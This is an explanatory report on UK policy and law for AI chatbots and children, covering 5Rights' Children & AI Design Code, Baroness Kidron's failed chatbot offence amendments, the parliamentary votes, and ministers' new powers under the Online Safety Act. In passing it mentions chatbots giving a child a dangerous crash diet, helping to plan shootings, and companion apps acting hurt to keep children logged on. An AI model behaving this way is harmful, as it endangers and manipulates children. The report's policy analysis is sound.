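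If they chose 16, the 14-year-old could no longer give valid consent to the companion's memory herself, and a provider relying on consent would need a parent's. But consent is only one of several lawful bases, and a provider might try to rely on its contract with the user or its legitimate interests instead. A higher age of consent would not change the AADC, which protects everyone under 18, or make the app's answers safer.

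### 5Rights' code for AI

5Rights has written its own standard, the *Children & AI Design Code*, for the parts of AI design that data law does not cover. Kidron launched it in Berlin in March 2025, and Alexandra Evans did much of the drafting. The named contributors include Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, the Oxford computer scientist Jun Zhao, the former deputy information commissioner Steve Wood, several people from the engineering standards body IEEE, and 5Rights' youth ambassadors. None is listed as working for a major AI developer, though some contributors chose to remain anonymous.

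The 5Rights code covers far more than the AADC. It applies to an AI system if children use it, or if it shapes a service they use, produces outputs likely to affect them or influences adults' decisions about them. It also applies if the training data includes children's data, which must be true of nearly every large language model.

A system must be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, and it must provide redress and uphold children's rights. Developers check it against these nine criteria in nine stages: preparation, intentions, data, development, deployment, monitoring, transparency, redress and decommissioning. They can start at any stage and go back to earlier ones.

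One of the code's examples is a company that wants to build a chatbot that gives users advice. In the preparation stage, the company appoints a senior person to be accountable for the project, brings in expertise on child development and gets its executives to approve the time and money. Under the code, a lack of resources is not a valid excuse.

The company then has to write down the chatbot's specific purpose. In another example, the code rejects "filters for user-generated content" as a stated purpose if the real aim is to show people how they would look after plastic surgery. "Emotional support" would presumably be rejected too if the company's real aim was to prolong conversations.

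Next, the company separately rates the risk of failing each criterion. According to the code, the analysis for an advice chatbot will differ for younger children, older children and children with learning difficulties. If the risk is too high, the company must change the plan or abandon it. It then tests the revised plan, and its executives sign a written record of the whole process.

In later stages, the company checks the data, designs and trains the system, and evaluates its performance before deciding whether to release it. The code recommends testing with simulated child users, which avoids exposing real children to harm. Such a test could catch the dangerous diet, and the safety criterion would require the company to address it even if the answer used no personal data.

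After release, the company monitors the chatbot, explains its risks to the public and handles complaints, which children must be able to make easily. It must also plan how to retire the chatbot responsibly. This matters because a child may experience the end of a companion app as losing a friend.

The work required depends on the risk to children, not the size of the company. A large firm whose chatbot only helps with parcel deliveries may need no new safeguards, while a start-up with a risky product needs the same ones as a large company would. Small developers might reasonably find this hard, especially since a product built on someone else's model is unlikely to conform if that model doesn't. A start-up making a companion app would need assurances from the model's developer, which has no legal duty to give them.

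The code is voluntary, and a company that follows it still makes most of the difficult judgements itself. In *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), 5Rights asked companies to adopt the code and asked legislators and regulators to turn its provisions into enforceable rules. It later offered the nine criteria to the Joint Committee as a basis for UK legislation. The 5Rights web page for the code names no developer or regulator that has adopted it, although a company could be using it without announcing it.

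## Baroness Kidron's chatbot amendments and the power Parliament enacted

While 5Rights was asking companies to adopt its code voluntarily, Baroness Kidron was trying to make it a crime to supply a dangerous chatbot. She used the Crime and Policing Bill, a long Home Office bill that also dealt with fly-tipping, knives and terrorism. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary debates, has her speeches in *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. In October 2025 she told the Lords that she was unsure whether the government wanted to settle the disagreement between Parliament and Ofcom about how much the Online Safety Act covers. She said she would use the Bill to deal with chatbots that suggest or facilitate illegal activity, whatever ministers did about that disagreement.

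### Amendments 479 and 480

Peers debated Baroness Kidron's first two chatbot amendments in committee on 27 November 2025. Amendment 480, as worded in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced illegal content for anyone, or content harmful to children for a user under 18. It took both definitions of content from the Online Safety Act, but not the Act's tests for whether a service involves live search or contact between users. It defined a chatbot as any generative AI system designed to engage people in a way that mimics human behaviour, which covers both Replika and ChatGPT.

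The penalty depended on whether the Act already regulated the provider. If it did, Ofcom would use its existing enforcement powers. Any other provider faced a fine of up to £20,000 and at least six months in prison. The developer of a small companion app could therefore have gone to prison for conduct that would have brought the owner of a large assistant only a civil penalty. Because a company cannot be imprisoned, a rich firm outside the Act might have faced only a fine of up to £20,000.

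Providers could defend themselves by showing that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a clear way to report problems. A regulated provider also had to notify Ofcom of a risk within 15 working days and agree how to reduce it. An unregulated provider had 15 working days to withdraw the chatbot or start fixing it. These defences worked much like safety duties, and providers that ignored them could be prosecuted.

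Amendment 479 created a similar offence for "generative AI search services", but with no defences. The National Crime Agency could impose penalties of up to £18 million on providers outside the Act. The amendment's definition covered any large language model that generates content from its training data and users' prompts, with no mention of searching, so it overlapped heavily with Amendment 480.

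The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the Act already covered many chatbots. Viscount Colville, who had signed both amendments, interrupted to ask about Replika, which he said 2% of children aged 9 to 17 had used. Hanson said he would consider the point, according to Parallel Parliament. He also objected that Ofcom enforces the Act mainly through civil penalties and prosecutes only when those are not enough.

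Officials had raised similar objections when Kidron sought an offence of supplying AI tools for making child abuse images. They cited legal challenges, operational difficulties and the regulators' limited capacity, but that offence was now in the Bill. This was a fair reply to a general complaint about difficulty. However, the earlier offence concerned tools built for a crime, while Amendment 480 would have applied to products that most people use lawfully.

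Another Kidron amendment would have required online services to assess the risk of people using them to create child abuse images, and to agree within 14 days on steps to reduce that risk. Peers rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

### The February announcement

By then the government had accepted that the Online Safety Act had a gap. In February 2026, the same month Ofcom explained why it could not investigate standalone Grok, ministers announced that they would put all chatbot providers under the illegal content duties. They also wanted to be able to act faster on age limits for addictive design features.

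Colette Collins-Walsh, head of UK affairs at the 5Rights Foundation, found it reassuring that the chatbot loophole would close and particularly encouraging that the technology secretary had signalled action on design features such as infinite scroll. She wanted to see the commitments in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme. The charity's main reservation was that illegal content duties would not cover wider harms to children's safety and development. It also asked the government to remove the obstacles preventing regulators from dealing with companies that evade their responsibilities.

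5Rights did not ask for new criminal offences in that statement. Earlier that month, its executive director, Leanda Barrington-Leach, had said the charity wanted legislation to go beyond banning children from certain platforms, prohibit manipulative design and provide enforceable, age-appropriate protections.

On 2 March the government tabled its own chatbot amendment, 429B. It gave the Secretary of State the power to create duties for chatbot providers later, in secondary legislation, but imposed none itself.

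### The offences of March 2026

Kidron returned on 18 March with a larger set of offences. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones says they would make it a strict offence to supply chatbots that produce harmful material, outlaw coercive design and hold senior executives personally liable. The first amendment she moved, 422D, dealt with terrorism and violence. It drew on work by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had just reported that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help plan shootings in the United States.

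The definition of a chatbot, given in full by Parallel Parliament, was close to the one in Amendment 480. It covered a generative AI system designed either to respond to commands in a way that mimics a human or to hold conversations that mimic human ones. Amendment 422D then created three offences:

- making available a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism or real-world violence, suggesting tactics or targets for it, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatens public safety;
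- making available a chatbot that nobody has assessed for the risk of producing such content;
- finding such a risk and releasing the chatbot to the public without taking steps to mitigate or manage it.

The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine, or both. A magistrates' court could impose a shorter sentence or a fine.

The two offences about risk assessment were the best part of the amendment, because a provider could know in advance what it had to do. The first offence was much harsher, because it did not require the provider to have intended or foreseen the content, and it dropped Amendment 480's defence of reasonable steps. A company might test its chatbot for months, fix every problem it found, and still commit the offence when a determined user got the chatbot to name a target.

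Another minister, Baroness Levitt, had raised this difficulty on 2 March, in a debate about software that generates intimate images. She said the criminal law very rarely punishes people for accidents. Kidron replied that somebody who accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". The comparison works well for a company that never tested its product but less well for one that did, because a food company can keep poison out of its food more reliably than an AI company can rule out every dangerous reply.

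Peers passed Amendment 422D by 203 votes to 148, defeating the government (UK Parliament). Later in the same sitting, they passed the government's power by 83 votes to 64 (UK Parliament), so the Bill went back to the Commons with both in it. In its briefing for MPs, the House of Commons Library (2026) listed separately a government amendment allowing ministers to change the Online Safety Act and non-government offences of creating or providing a chatbot that can make illegal content.

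### Ofcom or the criminal courts

Kidron's most important objection to the government's power was that it covered only illegal content. It would leave out much of what worried her and 5Rights, such as a companion app that manipulates a child without breaking any law.

She also complained that it did nothing for a family in trouble. Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints, and she said the police would not pursue a chatbot because it is not a person, so there is no perpetrator. A criminal offence would let the police investigate the supplier. That might not help a parent that night, but it would be more than the Online Safety Act offers.

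She argued that new duties were of little use when enforcement was already slow. In April she told the Lords that companies had paid only one fine under the Act, of £50,000.

Her last objection was that the power left too much to one minister. The wording was broad enough to cover almost any AI service, but officials had told her they meant to narrow it in the regulations and could not guarantee that generative AI or search would be covered. She thought it wrong for "one person in one department" to be able to rewrite an Act that Parliament had spent years debating. Hanson pointed out that peers could reject the regulations, but this is a limited safeguard because Parliament normally cannot amend secondary legislation, only accept or reject it. Lord Russell, who had served on the committee that scrutinises such legislation, called the quality of much of it "lamentable" and said that impact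 assessments were often missing, as Parallel Parliament reports.

Ministers answered that regulation by Ofcom would work better than prosecution. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Hanson argues that the offences would duplicate the Act's system, create uncertainty about companies' legal duties, and risk catching people who acted in good faith. He was right about the uncertainty, at least for the first offence in Amendment 422D. Duplication seems a smaller problem, since a companion app outside the Act had no duties under it.

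The government's best argument was that the offences would not apply to companies abroad. Hanson said some of the greatest risks come from overseas, and that the Act already covers foreign services with links to the UK. Parliament could have tried to write the offences to cover conduct abroad, but it would still have been difficult to put an executive from California on trial in London. Ofcom can at least fine a foreign company, or ask a court to cut off its income or block its service, though it may not do so often enough.

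According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers also told MPs that their approach was broader because Kidron's amendments would not cover image generators that create graphic images of people without their consent. The government's power does cover more technology, but it excludes legal content that is harmful to children, which Amendment 480 had included.

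### The votes in April

MPs rejected the chatbot offences on 14 April 2026. In the same debate, however, they backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. In place of Kidron's offences, the Commons proposed requiring the Secretary of State to report by the end of the year on progress towards using the new power.

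The Bill returned to the Lords two days later. Kidron said ministers had agreed to meet her only after tabling this offer, and that throughout the Bill she had been met with "process, not action", according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a former senior judge, called the government strong on discussion and weak on action. Hanson promised to show the draft regulations to Kidron, opposition spokespeople and the relevant committees of both Houses before laying them before Parliament. Kidron welcomed this, but said the regulations would still give parents and children nowhere to go. She asked peers to insist on the offences and send them back to the Commons.

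Peers refused by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament. Seven more votes for Kidron would have kept the offences under consideration, and Conservative absences probably decided the result. Less than half an hour earlier, 123 Conservative peers had voted against the government on an amendment about organisations linked to Iran. Only about 45 voted with Kidron, and none voted against her.

The vote ended the exchange between the Houses on chatbots, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note from June, still discussed the offences as a proposed amendment to the Act. Kidron's offences did not become law, and section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* instead provides for the progress report that the Commons offered in their place.

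Parliament did enact other AI offences, which may have added to the confusion. Winston Taylor lists one for making, possessing or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images, and another for making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images. Neither makes it a crime to supply a general-purpose chatbot because of a reply it generates.

### What ministers can do under section 216A

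Section 248 of the Act gives the government its power by inserting a new section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI output, or from people using AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are serious crimes that the Online Safety Act singles out, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse offences.

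An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. The definition covers Replika, ChatGPT, standalone Grok and Meta's assistant on Instagram, none of which has to connect users or search the web to qualify. It also covers a shop's customer service bot, but ministers may exempt particular kinds of service or write different rules for them, which could lead to the narrowing that worried Kidron.

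Ministers can give AI services the illegal content duties that user-to-user and search services already have, including duties to let users report content and make complaints. They can also require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material and deal with fraudulent advertisements. Ministers can write "corresponding or similar" duties instead of copying the existing ones, which would help address Rei-Anderson's objection that the Act's risk assessments suit viral posts better than private conversations.

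The section deals with two other problems in the old law. For AI-generated material, it drops part of the Act's definition of illegal content, apparently the part that limits it to user-generated content. Amendment 480 had borrowed the definition unchanged, which might have given a provider's lawyers grounds for argument. Ministers can also amend the Act's provisions on bots, so they could try to settle how a chatbot's reply can amount to an offence that requires intent.

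Ministers may extend Ofcom's powers to AI services, including its power to fine them, and may regulate services based abroad, so Kidron's complaint that the enacted power has nothing on enforcement is not quite right. But ministers would be extending the same Ofcom powers that she considers too weak. She was mostly right about redress. A parent could complain to the chatbot's provider under the new duties, but section 216A does not provide for an ombudsman or a right to go to court.

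The larger limitation is that the list of duties omits the children's safety duties. Some of the worst replies could still be covered, because encouraging suicide is a crime and the 2026 Act has new offences on encouraging serious self-harm. But a chatbot that gives a 14-year-old a dangerous crash diet is probably not producing illegal content, and neither is a companion chatbot that acts hurt when she tries to log off. Ministers can regulate the design of an AI service only so far as it relates to illegal content or priority offences.

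Ministers might be able to get around this with section 216A, which lets them change the Act's definitions so that an AI service counts as a user-to-user service. That change could make the service subject to the children's safety duties. But ministers may use the power only for purposes connected with illegal content and priority offences, so a company could reasonably challenge regulations that changed a definition to deal with legal content.

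### Section 214A and children's access

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 contains a second power that is not limited to illegal content. It came out of a dispute over whether to ban under-16s from social media, a ban that Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, wanted in the law. The new section 214A of the Online Safety Act lets the Secretary of State require providers to prevent or restrict children's access to specified internet services, or to particular features of them, to protect children from a risk of harm. Ministers decide which ages and services the rules cover. The 2026 Act also lets ministers raise the age of data consent.

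Winston Taylor's examples include daily time limits, restrictions at certain times of day and limits on contact with strangers. Ministers could apply some of these to companion apps. They could keep under-16s off the apps, turn off romantic role-play for them, or stop them using the apps after ten at night. The power is less suited to making a companion safer while a child is using it. If ministers let a 14-year-old use the app for an hour a day, the section does not obviously allow them to require that its dieting advice be sound.

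Lord Clement-Jones made a similar criticism on 27 April 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026). He said the government was regulating children's access when it should be changing the products, and that its proposal had no list of prohibited features, such as penalties for users who stop engaging.

Kidron's alternative in that debate came closer to what 5Rights had been asking for. She wanted action within eight months to prevent sycophantic, manipulative and exploitative features, and for services to comply with the children's codes of both Ofcom and the ICO. Her plan would also have let parents seek a court order when their child was at immediate risk. She said she would also vote for Nash's motion, and had drafted hers so that it would fall if his passed. Neither plan replaced the government's power in the final Act.

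The timetable was also disputed. Kidron said the version before the Lords gave ministers up to three years, while Clement-Jones wanted regulations within a year. The Act requires a progress statement within three months of its passing, by summer 2026, and the first regulations within 12 months of that statement. If ministers miss the 12-month deadline, they must explain why and then have six more months. Winston Taylor calculates that this allows 21 months at most.

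Ministers must also take account of the consultation *Growing up in the online world*, which ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026 and included questions about banning or restricting children's access to certain services.

Section 216A came into force as soon as the Crime and Policing Act passed, but it puts no duties on chatbot providers until ministers make regulations. The Act sets no deadline for those regulations and requires only that ministers produce the progress report by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations before Parliament first. In May, Winston Taylor thought it unlikely that the illegal content duties would extend to AI services before 2027.
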